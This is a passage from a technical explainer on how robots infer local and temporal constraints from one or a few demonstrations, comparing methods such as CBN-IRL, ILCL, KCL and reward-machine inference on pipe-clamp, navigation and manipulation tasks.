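With five features, each segment has 32 possible combinations of tests. CBN-IRL first discards any feature that doesn't stay consistent over some window of time. The clamp's progress along the pipe increases with every move, so the algorithm discards it. The angle stays close to zero for seven states in a row, so the algorithm keeps it. Each segment's constraint must then either include all the remaining tests or be empty, which reduces the 32 options to two.

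The clamp task suits this restriction because alignment and distance from the centreline start to matter at the same moment. In another task, the clamp might be free to tilt during the approach but still have to avoid collisions. If the tests for angle and collision both pass the filter, either both constraints apply during the approach or neither does, and neither can apply because the clamp tilts in the demonstration. An irrelevant feature that stayed constant would also become part of the constraint.

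CBN-IRL's constraints change during sampling, unlike BN-IRL's candidate subgoals, because moving one observation to another segment changes the averages. Recalculating the action values Q each time would be slow, so the algorithm chooses M evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest recorded value of each feature, calculates Q in advance for constraints centred on them, and uses the Q for the closest constraint during sampling.

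For twelve candidate subgoals and ten possible average angles, that means solving 132 planning problems, including those with no constraint, instead of BN-IRL's twelve. It is also less precise, because ten values between 0 and 40 degrees are 4.4 degrees apart. The algorithm would round the true average of 1 degree to zero, which would reduce the permitted tilt from 3 degrees to 2.

### From the recording to a new pipe

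The clamp moves continuously, and a fine grid over its five dimensions would be far too large. Park and colleagues instead sample states at random around a guidance path, a series of straight lines from the start to the goal. They connect neighbouring states to form a graph, then grow its separate pieces towards one another until they join. Denser sampling near the surfaces of objects keeps narrow passages connected. The graph also includes some states in which the clamp touches the pipe, because the robot has to learn to avoid collisions.

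Next, a modified version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm converts the recording into moves on this graph by finding a short route that stays close to the recorded one. The sampler described above then runs on that route. In the clamp example, it should return a first subtask with the mouth of the pipe as its subgoal and no constraint, and a second with the far end as its subgoal and limits on angle and distance from the centreline.

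Each subgoal is a set of feature values, such as "full progress along the pipe". To turn it back into a place on a new pipe, CBN-IRL looks for the nearest state that has those values and satisfies the constraint. A trajectory optimiser called TrajOpt then searches for the shortest smooth path to that state on which every point passes the active tests.

In the first subtask, the clamp can move straight to the mouth of the pipe at any angle. The second subtask begins when it arrives. If the pipe is bent, the most direct path to the far end would cut through open air, too far from the centreline. The optimiser therefore has to bend the path along with the pipe, although the demonstration contained no bends.

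### Tests in two dimensions

In the first test, an agent had to go around a semicircular wall while keeping a certain distance from it. Park and colleagues trained each method on one demonstration, on a graph of 5,000 states, and then tested whether it could reproduce the path. They scored the result by dynamic time warping, which matches the points of two paths even if one moves faster than the other, and adds up the distances between matched points.

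BN-IRL and CBN-IRL each found two subgoals, but only CBN-IRL followed the curve. Raising η gave BN-IRL more subgoals and brought it closer to the curve, though CBN-IRL had the lowest error throughout. Two forms of maximum-entropy IRL did much worse. Because the training and test environments were identical, this test shows that constraints can describe a curved path compactly, but not that they transfer to new environments.

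The second test did require transfer. The agent saw one demonstration in a winding passage between two walls, then had to travel through 1,000 others, each following a sine curve with a random height, frequency and phase. On average, CBN-IRL stayed closer to the reference paths than BN-IRL at both a low and a high setting of η. According to the text, BN-IRL had 2 and 16 subgoals at those settings. The larger number reduced its error, but the error remained higher than CBN-IRL's.

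One of the seven features in this test was the ratio of the agent's distances from the two walls. Park and colleagues had generated the reference paths by keeping a certain distance between the walls, so holding that feature constant nearly reproduces them. CBN-IRL still had to select it over the other six, which measured distances from the start, the goal and the edges of the walls.

### Passing the clamp through bent pipes

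For the main test, Park and colleagues trained each method on a single simulated demonstration with a straight pipe, then tested it from 100 random starting poses on each of four pipes. Every method passed its reward or constraints to a trajectory optimiser, and one of the methods compared was a hand-designed reward function. The table shows the number of successes out of 100. Where a method has two figures, they come from a low and a high setting of η.

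| Method | Straight | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBN-IRL | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 97, 98 | 95, 98 |
| BN-IRL | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Hand-designed reward | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |

BN-IRL's extra subgoals made no difference. Park and colleagues explain that a large set of subgoals can describe one particular path but may be too coarse for a curve of a different length. The table's caption gives 3 and 17 subgoals for BN-IRL and 2 and 8 for CBN-IRL, but the main text gives 2 and 16 for BN-IRL, the same figures as in the sine-curve test.

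They also tried two tasks on a real UR5 robot arm, which again learned from simulated demonstrations in simpler surroundings. In one, the robot learned from a demonstration on a pegboard with two holes and then inserted a screwdriver into a new board, holding the angle steady once it reached the first subgoal. In the other, it passed the clamp along a real pipe with several bends. A camera on its wrist located the pipe by matching depth measurements to a geometric model the robot already had. The paper describes successful runs on both tasks but gives no success rate.

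### How much the clamp test shows

CBN-IRL's success on bent pipes depends heavily on its features. Two of the five measure the clamp's distance from the centreline and its angle to the pipe, so keeping both near zero means following the pipe, whatever its shape. Choosing these features required already knowing that distance and angle mattered. CBN-IRL inferred which features to hold steady, at what values and during which part of the task. That is still useful, since people can often list what might matter without knowing when it does.

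Park and colleagues supplied other information too. In the pipe experiments, they ran the guidance path through points at the edges and bends of each pipe, so the graph had plenty of states in the right region. They also gave the robot the geometry of its surroundings. They tuned ζ by trial and error to make the results resemble the demonstrations, and loosened it in the semicircle test because the graph was coarse. But you can't tell from a demonstration in a straight pipe how much slack a bend will need.

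The hand-designed reward is the most interesting comparison because even people who understood the task didn't write a reward that worked on the hardest pipe. This fits the earlier argument that a penalty suited to one pipe may be too small for another. But the paper reports results for only one hand-designed reward, which doesn't rule out that another would have worked, and larger penalties might have done better.

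Park and colleagues didn't test a version of CBN-IRL with the same constraint throughout the task, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from its main idea, making constraints local. A global alignment rule would probably fail from a tilted starting pose, but nobody measured how often. They did test an ordinary shortest-path planner, which succeeded when one subgoal was enough and someone specified collision avoidance by hand.

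None of the baselines in the table learns constraints, and the paper discusses Chou and colleagues' 2018 method without testing it. The group behind this paper later made comparisons with other constraint learners in *ILCL* (2025), whose method learns constraints on the order of events. One of the two constraint-learning baselines was the group's own method from *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023).

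The number of runs is less of a worry. With 95 successes out of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 89 to 98 per cent, and the other methods never succeeded. But the runs differed only in the clamp's starting pose. All four columns depend on a single demonstration, so the interval doesn't measure how often CBN-IRL would infer the wrong constraint from a different demonstration.

### Dividing the recording first

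Earlier methods for robots usually found the segments and then worked out what was special about each one. Park and colleagues give two examples, one from 2012 and one from 2016.

The 2012 method, constructing skill trees (CST), comes from *Robot Learning from Demonstration by Constructing Skill Trees* (Konidaris, Kuindersma and colleagues). CST is given the reward and calculates the return from each moment of the recording onwards. It predicts that return from a few relevant variables, such as the robot's distance from a door. It starts a new segment when different variables predict the return better, or when the return curve becomes too complicated for one simple formula.

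Konidaris and colleagues tested CST on a mobile robot that a person steered through a door and up to a panel, which the robot then pushed. They discarded three of the twelve recordings because of missing data. CST divided the other nine sensibly and merged eight of them into a single chain of skills, such as driving to the door and pushing it open. The robot needed one to three demonstrations of each skill before it could repeat it reliably.

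CST chooses its segments and their relevant variables together, so it's only partly an example of separate estimation. The larger difference from CBN-IRL is that CST doesn't infer constraints. It can identify that the clamp's angle matters inside a pipe, but it doesn't set limits on that angle.

Li and Berenson (2016), in *Learning Object Orientation Constraints and Guiding Constraints for Narrow Passages*, divide a single demonstration by how much room the object has to move. Their algorithm samples poses around each recorded pose and computes the fraction that are free of collisions and reachable by a direct motion. When someone takes a nut off a stud, for example, this fraction is low while the nut is on the stud and rises sharply once it comes off. The algorithm smooths the fraction over time, fits a series of flat steps to it, and starts a new segment at each step.

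The method then encloses each segment's feasible poses in a box that limits position and orientation. It shrinks the box until more than half of the sampled poses inside are feasible, or until only the demonstrated poses fit. If an object can move almost freely, its segment has no box. A separate rule covers requirements that don't come from collisions, such as keeping a cup upright. If the object's rotation about some axis stays within a range of 45 degrees throughout the demonstration, the robot must keep it within that range too.

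The method worked in all 50 trials on each of five tasks, four of which involved changing a tyre. Without the learned constraints, the same planner solved none of the four tyre tasks within three minutes. Given 30 minutes per attempt, it succeeded once, on the task of removing a nut. The constraints also worked when Li and Berenson moved the start or goal and added obstacles, with 50 successes out of 50 on three modified tasks.

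This method would probably divide the clamp recording in the right place, because a clamp has much less room inside a pipe than outside it. But its box is fixed to the reference object and can't bend, so a box fitted to a straight pipe wouldn't fit a curved one, whereas CBN-IRL's features adapt to the new shape. Li and Berenson's method also can't find the start of a rule that has nothing to do with physical space. In the paint example, the rug is just as easy to cross with an open tin as without one, so the fraction of feasible poses wouldn't change when the rule began.

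Li and Berenson acknowledge that their algorithm can infer a constraint that the task doesn't have when it learns from one demonstration. For removing a tyre from its hub, it inferred an unnecessary limit on the tyre's orientation. This limit cut planning time by about 60 per cent, but it would prevent the robot from solving a version of the task that needed a very different rotation. CBN-IRL may also infer a false constraint whenever a feature stays steady by chance.

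### Help from the demonstrator

*C-LEARN* (Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah, 2017) avoids the segmentation problem by asking the user to mark the important poses, called keyframes. For each type of object and grasp, the user first gives seven demonstrations with the object in different places. Whatever varies little across the demonstrations is probably a requirement, so the system compares the variation with thresholds to pick constraints, such as keeping two axes parallel or moving in a straight line, from a catalogue.

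A new task with several steps then needs only one demonstration. C-LEARN matches the reaching and grasping steps to its stored examples and infers the remaining constraints from the new recording. A two-armed robot completed 35 out of 40 trials on four tasks by itself, and all 40 when an operator could make corrections. One of the tasks, pulling a cylinder out of a larger one with the same axis, is similar to the clamp problem. When Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah removed the constraints on motion between keyframes, the planned motion for this task failed.

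Unlike a single recording, the extra demonstrations show which features vary when nothing restricts them. But the user has to mark every keyframe and record each kind of grasp in advance. The planner also didn't handle collision avoidance. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah attribute the failures that occurred without operator help to the robot's imprecise movements, not to wrong constraints.

A robot can also gather the missing evidence itself. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Li and Brock, 2026) starts from the problem that different physical constraints can produce nearly the same motion. If a door handle is 80 cm from the hinge and someone pulls it 5 cm, its path differs from a straight line by only about 0.4 mm, so a recording of that motion could easily be mistaken for one of a drawer opening.

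Their system first divides the demonstration using several kinds of sensor data. It then replays the motion with small exploratory movements and uses the contact forces to classify each segment as sliding in a line, turning about an axis, moving across a surface or moving freely. People correct it when it fails in a new situation. The robot succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on seven real tasks, including locks, drawers and furniture assembly. This method works for constraints that produce contact forces, but it couldn't reveal that the owner doesn't want paint on the rug.

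### Solving for boundaries and limits in one step

*Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates segments and constraints together, as the earlier CBN-IRL does, but without sampling. Its method, Keypoint Constraint Learning (KCL), tracks points on objects in a video and assumes that the demonstrator moves them as little as the constraints allow. It then uses the KKT conditions to search for stage boundaries and constraint limits that would make the recorded motion close to optimal.

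KCL doesn't require tuning a tolerance like ζ. For example, if the demonstrator steers a cup round an obstacle, the closest approach determines the safe distance. KCL also removes individual constraints that don't help explain the motion, so it isn't limited to keeping all of them or none.

In a simulated rope-tying task, KCL's estimates of both stage boundaries and both distance limits were close to the true values. Qiu and colleagues had specified which kinds of constraint each stage might have. Given three possible sequences of stages, KCL selected the right one, but that sequence's error was less than 1 per cent below the runner-up's. In a noisier recording, such a small difference might not identify the right sequence.

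KCL did better than three rival methods on single-stage tasks. When a simulated robot arm carried a cup past an obstacle, KCL satisfied the learned constraints in all 1,000 trials, compared with 65 per cent for the best rival. That measure favours KCL because it uses the limits that KCL itself inferred. The best rival kept the cup clear of the obstacle in 98 per cent of trials. Qiu and colleagues also tested KCL on a real robot with two multi-stage tasks, pouring from a cup and placing a hammer on a shelf. KCL succeeded in all five trials of each, but they didn't run the rival methods on either task.

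## Constraints on the order of events

A local constraint applies while the demonstrator is heading for a particular subgoal. Other rules, such as "Don't enter the room until the cleaning is done," depend on what has already happened, whatever the robot is doing now.

If a task always runs in the same order, a method that divides the recording into segments can attach a rule such as "stay out of the room" to the cleaning segment, and the robot follows the rule by repeating the segments in order. This stops working when the order can vary or something unplanned happens. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a recharging tile without touching lava, and that must visit a drying tile first if it has stepped in water. The robot never steps in water on purpose, so no subgoal marks when the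 drying rule takes effect.

### Why the present state isn't enough

Suppose a hospital robot must visit a cleaning station before it enters a ward. Both open off the same corridor, and the state records only the robot's position. On a good run, the robot goes to the station, returns to the corridor, enters the ward and returns to the corridor. On a bad run, it visits the ward first.

The two runs contain the same four moves in a different order. A hard constraint that forbids any of these moves therefore rules out both runs, and one that forbids none of them permits both. Without discounting, penalties and cost constraints can't distinguish the runs either, because the moves add up to the same total in either order. Discounting makes the totals differ, but only according to how early each move comes, not what came before it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that some objectives, such as "do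 this before that", need more than a reward based on the present state.

As with the open tin of paint, adding a variable to the state solves the problem. The variable starts at "not clean", which means the robot may not enter the ward, and changes to "clean" when the robot reaches the station. A finite automaton generalises this idea. It has a fixed number of nodes, and the current node and the latest event determine the next node. The hospital robot needs only two nodes, one for "not clean" and one for "clean".

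The learner again has to find the right variable to add to the state. Adding the whole history would cover every possibility, but 20 moves with two options each produce more than a million histories. Researchers therefore look for a small automaton or a short formula that tracks only the parts of the history that matter.

### One sentence as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". "Always p" means that p holds at every moment of the run, and "eventually p" means that it holds at some moment. "p until q" means that q holds at some moment and p holds at every moment before that. The hospital rule becomes

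(not ward) until clean,

where "ward" means that the robot is in the ward and "clean" that it is at the cleaning station. The bad run breaks this formula because the robot is in the ward before it first reaches the station.

The formula is slightly stricter than the English sentence. A robot that stays in the corridor all day never enters the ward, but it still breaks the formula because it never reaches the station. To allow this, we can write

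((not ward) until clean) or always (not ward).

The good run satisfies both formulas, so a recording of it can't tell us which one the demonstrator had in mind.

### How ILCL finds a formula

*ILCL* (inverse logic-constraint learning) infers such formulas when the task reward is known. It alternates between finding a formula that the demonstrations satisfy but the robot's own runs violate, and training a new policy to maximize reward under that formula.

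ILCL builds its formulas from threshold tests on single features, such as "the distance to the nearest blue region is more than θ". Each feature gives two tests, "more than" and "less than". Besides the three operators above, ILCL uses "next p", meaning that p holds one step later, and "p release q", meaning that q holds up to and including the moment when p first holds, or throughout if p never does. Applying "next", "eventually" and "always" to every test, and "until" and "release" to every pair of tests, produces 6κ + 8κ² starting formulas for κ features. The navigation tasks have ten features, so there are 860 starting formulas. ILCL uses a subset of these and adds random variations.

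A genetic algorithm then improves the formulas. A formula's score is the share of the robot's earlier runs that break it, or zero if any demonstration breaks it. The algorithm chooses each formula's thresholds to maximise this score, subtracts a penalty for length, and keeps the best formulas as parents. It makes new formulas by swapping parts between two parents, or by inserting, replacing or deleting a part of one.

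Suppose the hospital robot gets more reward the sooner it reaches the ward. Its first policy ignores the station, so all 20 of its runs break both "eventually clean" and "(not ward) until clean". Both formulas score 1, and the length penalty favours "eventually clean". A policy trained under that formula goes to the ward before the station. With 20 of these runs added, "eventually clean" scores 0.5, while "(not ward) until clean" still scores 1.

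To train a policy, ILCL converts the formula into an automaton and adds the current node to the state. A formula such as "eventually clean" can fail only at the end of a run, which makes it hard to tell which steps caused the failure. ILCL gives the whole run a cost between 0 and 1, based on whether and how badly it violated the formula. Each step's cost is then the average cost of the stored runs that contain it. If four out of ten such runs have a cost of 1 and the others have a cost of 0, the step's cost is 0.4. A Lagrange multiplier weighs these costs against the task reward.

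The alternation doesn't always end with the best formula. After several rounds, ILCL returns the one whose policy comes closest to the demonstrator's actions.

### Tests in familiar and new environments

The researchers used four simulated tasks. In the avoidance task, a point robot had to reach a goal while avoiding red regions throughout and blue ones until it had reached a green one. In the ordering task, it had to visit red, green and blue in that order. In the wiping task, a roller had to press on a surface between two points and stay off it elsewhere. In the peg task, a gripper had to insert a thin peg into a shallow hole. The peg had to stay in contact with the hole once it tilted past a certain angle, and with the gripper's jaw until it was fully in.

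They compared ILCL with five other methods. Three infer constraints on the current state and action: the neural-network method described earlier, the group's own TCL, and MTICL, which alternates like ILCL but learns a numerical constraint. The other two, Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL, learn policies with several levels, so that a high-level choice can last for many steps. Every method received the same features related to the true constraint, and Option-GAIL and Hier-AIRL also received features related to the reward. ILCL therefore started with the distance to blue as a candidate feature and only had to infer how it entered the rule.

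In the training environments, ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task. On the avoidance task, its rate was as high as 32.5 per cent, which the paper reports as 50.4 per cent below that of Hier-AIRL, the next-best method.

For the transfer test, the researchers kept each learned constraint and trained a new policy in every new environment. Ten navigation environments had a larger workspace and different regions, and four wiping environments had wavy surfaces. In four peg environments, the hole tilted by 45 or 90 degrees in either direction, compared with at most 10 degrees in training. The other methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9 per cent of runs, except for Hier-AIRL on the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. ILCL again had the lowest violation rates, but it still broke the rule in 63.3 per cent of runs on the peg task.

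Most of the peg violations were small. The researchers attribute the violations to the measure, which counts a whole run as a violation if it breaks the constraint even for a moment, and to the policy training, in which a large enough reward can outweigh a violation. To judge the formulas separately, they took example formulas and evaluated only runs that obeyed them.

| Task | Demonstrations | New environments | Runs that broke the true rule while obeying the learned formula |
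|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | 20 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Ordering | 20 | 10 | 18.5% |
| Wiping | 100 | 4 | 0% |
| Peg | 100 | 4 | 11.2% |

The drop from 63.3 to 11.2 per cent suggests that most failures on the peg task came from the policy rather than the formula. But the lower figure comes from one example, which may not be typical of the five constraints ILCL learned for this task.

The comparison with the three constraint learners is partly a test of memory. The learners use only the present state and action, so they could not represent "red, then green, then blue", and the researchers didn't test a version with a memory variable. But the learners also did badly on the wiping task, where the state includes the roller's position relative to both points and the rule "press if you are between them" hardly needs memory. A lack of memory may therefore not fully explain their poor results.

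The researchers also used the peg constraint, learned in simulation, on a real robot arm. After four hours of policy training for each hole, the arm inserted the peg at tilts of 90, 60 and −25 degrees. The paper gives no success rate.

### Reading the learned formulas

A person can check a formula in a way that they can't check a neural network. For the avoidance task, the true rule was

(always red > 0.2) and (blue > 0.25 until green < 0.08),

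where each colour stands for the distance to the nearest region of that colour. One of ILCL's formulas was

((always red > 0.205) and blue > 0.267) until green < 0.081.

The thresholds are nearly right, but moving the brackets allows the robot to enter red if it starts in a green region, because the "until" is then satisfied immediately.

For the ordering task, ILCL found "((eventually blue) until green) until red", with suitable distances. This broadly requires red, then green, then blue, though it takes some work to see why. It also lets a robot that starts in a red region skip the other two, so even a short formula may need careful checking before anyone relies on it.

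### Choosing from a list of specifications

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' 2017 method infers a task specification, which divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It compares how often the demonstrator satisfies each candidate specification with how often random actions would. If all N demonstrations satisfy a candidate that random actions satisfy with probability q, the candidate's posterior probability is proportional to 1/qᴺ.

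Suppose random actions satisfy one specification 50 per cent of the time and a stricter one 10 per cent of the time. Five demonstrations that satisfy both favour the stricter one by 3,125 to 1, but a single demonstration favours it by only 5 to 1. A specification that accepted only the recorded runs would score even higher, for the same reason that Scobee and Sastry's likelihood favours forbidding everything unseen, so the result depends on which candidate specifications are considered.

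In the water-and-lava example, the list had 930 candidates, and the robot already knew that it should recharge and avoid lava. Five demonstrations were enough to find the missing rule exactly: if the robot has been in water, it must visit a drying tile before it reaches a recharging tile, without entering water again in between. The search took about 95 seconds. It calculated q for only 172 candidates, because when one specification implies another and both fit the same demonstrations, the stricter one always scores at least as well.

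*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaced the underlying model with maximum causal entropy and reduced the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of a run. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) narrows the search to conditions that always hold, subtasks to complete, and an order between subtasks. But it learns from runs labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and a single good demonstration provides no unacceptable runs.

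### Inferring an automaton from one or two demonstrations

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) does not use a fixed list. Its method, DISS, starts with a small automaton that describes a task and works out how someone doing that task would probably behave. If the automaton accepts a run that would have been easier than the one the demonstrator chose, DISS labels the easier run a failure. It then searches for small automata that agree with all the labels so far, and repeats the process. The best automaton has the lowest sum of its size and the improbability of the demonstration under that automaton.

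In one experiment, DISS started with the rules that the agent had to recharge and avoid lava. It also had one unfinished demonstration, in which wind pushed the agent into water and the agent then detoured to a drying tile. DISS needed fewer than six iterations to find a probable automaton that included the drying rule. In another experiment, it started with no rules and recovered most of the task from two complete demonstrations. The searches took about six and nine minutes, respectively.

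The single recording was enough to infer the drying rule only because the wind caused the agent to get wet. If the agent had stayed dry and gone straight to the recharging tile, the recording would have contained no evidence of the rule.

A demonstration can also fail to reveal a required order when that order is the most efficient one anyway. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) looks for the shortest formula under which the demonstrator couldn't have done much better. In one test, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. From one demonstration, the method learned "mug before coffee machine" but missed "coffee machine before goal", because the most efficient route passed the coffee machine first. It recovered the missing rule from a second demonstration on another floor plan,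 where the robot had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal.

The same method learned a drink-making task for a robot arm from two human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. This took three iterations of 30 minutes each.

### Rewards that depend on history

A reward machine is an automaton that gives a reward each time it processes an event. Unlike a yes-or-no specification, it can give a reward of 2 for strong coffee and 1 for weak coffee. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers a reward machine from behaviour using the same softmax model as ordinary Bayesian IRL.

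The algorithm starts from a random machine and repeatedly changes some of its transitions and rewards. It keeps a change that makes the machine more probable, and sometimes keeps one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. Its inputs are the number of nodes, the possible rewards and the label of every state, such as "office". It also assumes from the start that machines are more probable if they mostly stay in the same node and give no reward.

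| Gridworld | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharging | 3 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee delivery | 3 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Weak and strong coffee | 4 | 300 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner can outscore the expert because the expert made deliberate errors in the simulation, while the learner fully optimised the machine it had inferred. These results are the best of three searches, and they don't test transfer because they come from the same gridworlds as the demonstrations. Topper and colleagues didn't run the 2017 specification method for comparison because their problems allow millions of machines, and checking which specifications imply which others would have taken weeks or months.

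It is clearer what behaviour can reveal about a reward machine in principle. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, use the fact that if an agent's action probabilities in the same state differ after two histories, those histories must lead to different nodes of the machine. For example, the hospital robot heads for the station when it is first in the corridor and for the ward later. They prove that enough such comparisons determine the machine, apart from differences that never affect behaviour in that environment. But the proof assumes that the learner knows the action probabilities after every history up to some length, and a single run shows only one action after each history it contains. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, remove the need for labelled states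 and let the learner request extensions to particular trajectories.

### The price of a larger search

When rules can be more expressive, more of them fit the demonstrations by coincidence, so the learner needs either more demonstrations or more help. The table shows what each method used in its experiments, which may be more than it needed.

| Method | Demonstrations | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|
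| ILCL | 20 or 100 | Task reward and relevant features |
| 2017 specification search | 5 | 930 candidates and the rest of the task |
| DISS, adding one rule | 1 | Tile colours and the rest of the task |
| DISS, whole task | 2 | Tile colours |
| LTL search, drink-making task | 2 | Approximate regions and the form of the cost |
| Reward machine search | 100 to 1,000 | Number of nodes, possible rewards and state labels |

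Of these methods, only DISS recovered its intended history-dependent rule from one demonstration. The test used an 8-by-8 grid, and the rest of the task was already known. The 2020 LTL method also used one demonstration, but it missed part of the order of events.

The experiments with ILCL used at least 20 demonstrations. Using only one would probably be risky because of how ILCL scores candidate rules. If the hospital robot happened to pass a window on its way to the station, and the policies ILCL trained did not, "(not ward) until window" would score as highly as the real rule and be just as short. A second demonstration that reached the station without passing the window would eliminate this false rule.

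## What one demonstration can and cannot establish

The hospital robot passed the window by coincidence, but a learner with only that recording could mistake the coincidence for a rule. A feature can also stay constant because the demonstrator prefers it or because the surroundings leave no alternative. These causes can all produce the same recording, even though the robot should behave differently in each case.

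### Four reasons a feature can stay constant

A woman walks from one door of a dance studio to another, staying within half a metre of the wall. Perhaps the studio bans outdoor shoes on the dance floor, which is a constraint. Perhaps she likes the view from the windows, which is a preference. Stacked chairs may fill the rest of the room, in which case the physics of the task keeps her by the wall. Or both doors may be beside the same wall, so the shortest route happens to run along it.

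The next day she has to reach a door on the far side, and crossing the floor would save time. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Why she stayed by the wall | Crossing saves a little time | Crossing saves a lot | Crossing saves a lot and the room is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint: no outdoor shoes | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Preference: the view | Stays | Crosses | Crosses |
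| Physics: stacked chairs | Stays | Stays | Crosses |
| Chance: both doors by the wall | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |

Each explanation gives a different row, so a few well-chosen errands would tell them apart. The original recording contains none of these situations.

A constraint is hard to detect when the demonstrator would behave the same way without it. If a studio bans outdoor shoes on part of its floor, but both doors are beside the same wall, the demonstrator may take the same route between them with or without the ban. The demonstration then gives the learner no evidence of a rule that the robot needs.

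A strong preference produces the same behavior as a constraint when the alternative isn't good enough to outweigh it. If a walker would give up the view only to save at least two minutes, she won't cross when crossing saves less than that, and her walk fits a ban on crossing equally well. Liu and colleagues describe this ambiguity between rewards and constraints.

A demonstrated motion can look deliberate when the physical surroundings forced it. If the clamp fits tightly inside the pipe, the pipe's walls keep it aligned, and the demonstrator may have paid no attention to the angle. The recording then doesn't show whether the robot may tilt the clamp in a wider pipe.

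A feature of the demonstration can stay constant by chance because the demonstrator had no reason to change it. For example, the clamp's rotation about its own axis may stay at zero only because the demonstrator never needed to turn their wrist. A robot that treats zero rotation as a rule could get stuck at a bend where its own arm has to roll the clamp.

A feature that stays constant is evidence of a rule only to the extent that its constancy would be unlikely without one. Suppose a feature always stays constant under a rule and stays constant 30 per cent of the time without it. Observing that it stays constant then favours the rule by 1/0.3, or about 3.3 to 1. In the tight pipe, the clamp stays aligned with or without a rule, so the ratio is 1 to 1 however long the recording is.

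The earlier calculation, in which seven aligned moves made the alignment constraint about 500,000 times as likely, may overstate the evidence. The softmax model treats each move as a separate choice, so without the constraint, all seven would have to be aligned by coincidence. But people who start with a level wrist tend to keep it level, so seven aligned moves may provide little more evidence than one.

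### Counting coincidences

Suppose a learner tracks 20 features, none of which matters to the demonstrator, and each has a probability of 0.3 of staying within tolerance by accident. One demonstration then yields 20 × 0.3 = 6 false constraints on average. With three independent demonstrations, a feature has to stay within tolerance in all three, which has a probability of 0.3³ = 0.027. The expected number of false constraints falls to 0.54, and with five demonstrations it falls to 0.05.

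Now suppose that two of the 20 features are real rules. One demonstration yields those two plus an average of 18 × 0.3 = 5.4 false ones, so about 27 per cent of the inferred constraints are real. After three demonstrations, about 80 per cent are real.

Local constraints make the problem worse. If the learner divides the recording into two segments, each feature can be mistaken for a constraint in either one, so the expected number of false constraints in the first example doubles to 12. It may be even higher, because a feature has less time to drift in a short segment. CBN-IRL's filter can make this kind of error because it keeps any feature that holds steady over some window.

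How much additional demonstrations help also depends on whether they are independent. Three recordings of the same straight pipe on the same table all show the same constant height because the setup is the same. One recording with the pipe at an angle would do more to remove the false rule that height must stay constant than ten more recordings of the original setup.

Extra demonstrations can also make the learner discard a real rule. If the demonstrator has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the rule in each recording, a learner that rejects any broken rule has only a 77 per cent chance of keeping it after five recordings.

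### What the learner has to bring

The simplest way to reduce false constraints is to give the learner a shorter list of candidate features. With five irrelevant features on the list instead of 20, the expected number of false constraints from one demonstration falls from 6 to 1.5. But someone has to choose the list, and the learner can't recover a rule about a feature they leave out.

A prior also helps, and with evidence this weak, the conclusion depends mostly on it. If two of 20 candidate rules are real, each has a prior probability of 10 per cent, which one demonstration raises to 27 per cent. If the learner had started at 50 per cent, the same demonstration would have raised the probability to 77 per cent.

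When the form of a constraint is known, the problem can reduce to finding a single number. In one experiment, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* used one demonstration for each of four simulated systems. For a swimmer and a quadcopter, the learner was given the centre of a spherical obstacle and had to find its size. For a half-cheetah and an ant, it was given that the constraint was a limit on horizontal position and had to find the limit. It wasn't given the dynamics, so it fitted a model of them to the same demonstration.

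The learner then used the KKT conditions to find the value that made the demonstration closest to optimal. It recovered the quadcopter's obstacle exactly and gave the swimmer's obstacle a radius of 0.22 instead of 0.20. It placed the half-cheetah's limit at −2.98 and the ant's at −2.05, when both were actually −3. The researchers link the ant's larger error to its demonstration, which fitted the optimality conditions less well.

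This is a good result for one recording, but the constraint's existence and shape were specified in advance. The learner only had to estimate from the recording how large the obstacle was or where the limit lay.

### When the demonstrator is careless

The learner can also compare the recording with a model of what the demonstrator would otherwise have done. A single choice can then be strong evidence, but only if the model accurately describes how carefully the demonstrator chooses.

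Suppose the woman in the studio can cross the floor diagonally, which is 10 m, or follow two walls, which is 14 m. She follows the walls. Under the maximum-entropy model, with a loss of 1 point per metre and β = 1, she would do so only 1.8 per cent of the time without a ban. With a ban she would always do so, which gives odds of about 56 to 1 in favour of the ban. If she is on the phone and barely notices where she is going, β might be 0.25. She would then follow the walls 27 per cent of the time without a ban, and the odds would fall to 3.7 to 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 would therefore overestimate the strength of the evidence by a factor of 15.

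The error is worse for a learner that assumes perfect choices. Suppose the ban covers only the middle of the floor, and a permitted 12 m route goes round it. The woman overlooks this route and walks 14 m. The learner infers that every route shorter than 14 m breaks a rule, including the permitted one. The inferred constraint is therefore too strict, and the robot avoids part of the floor it could safely use.

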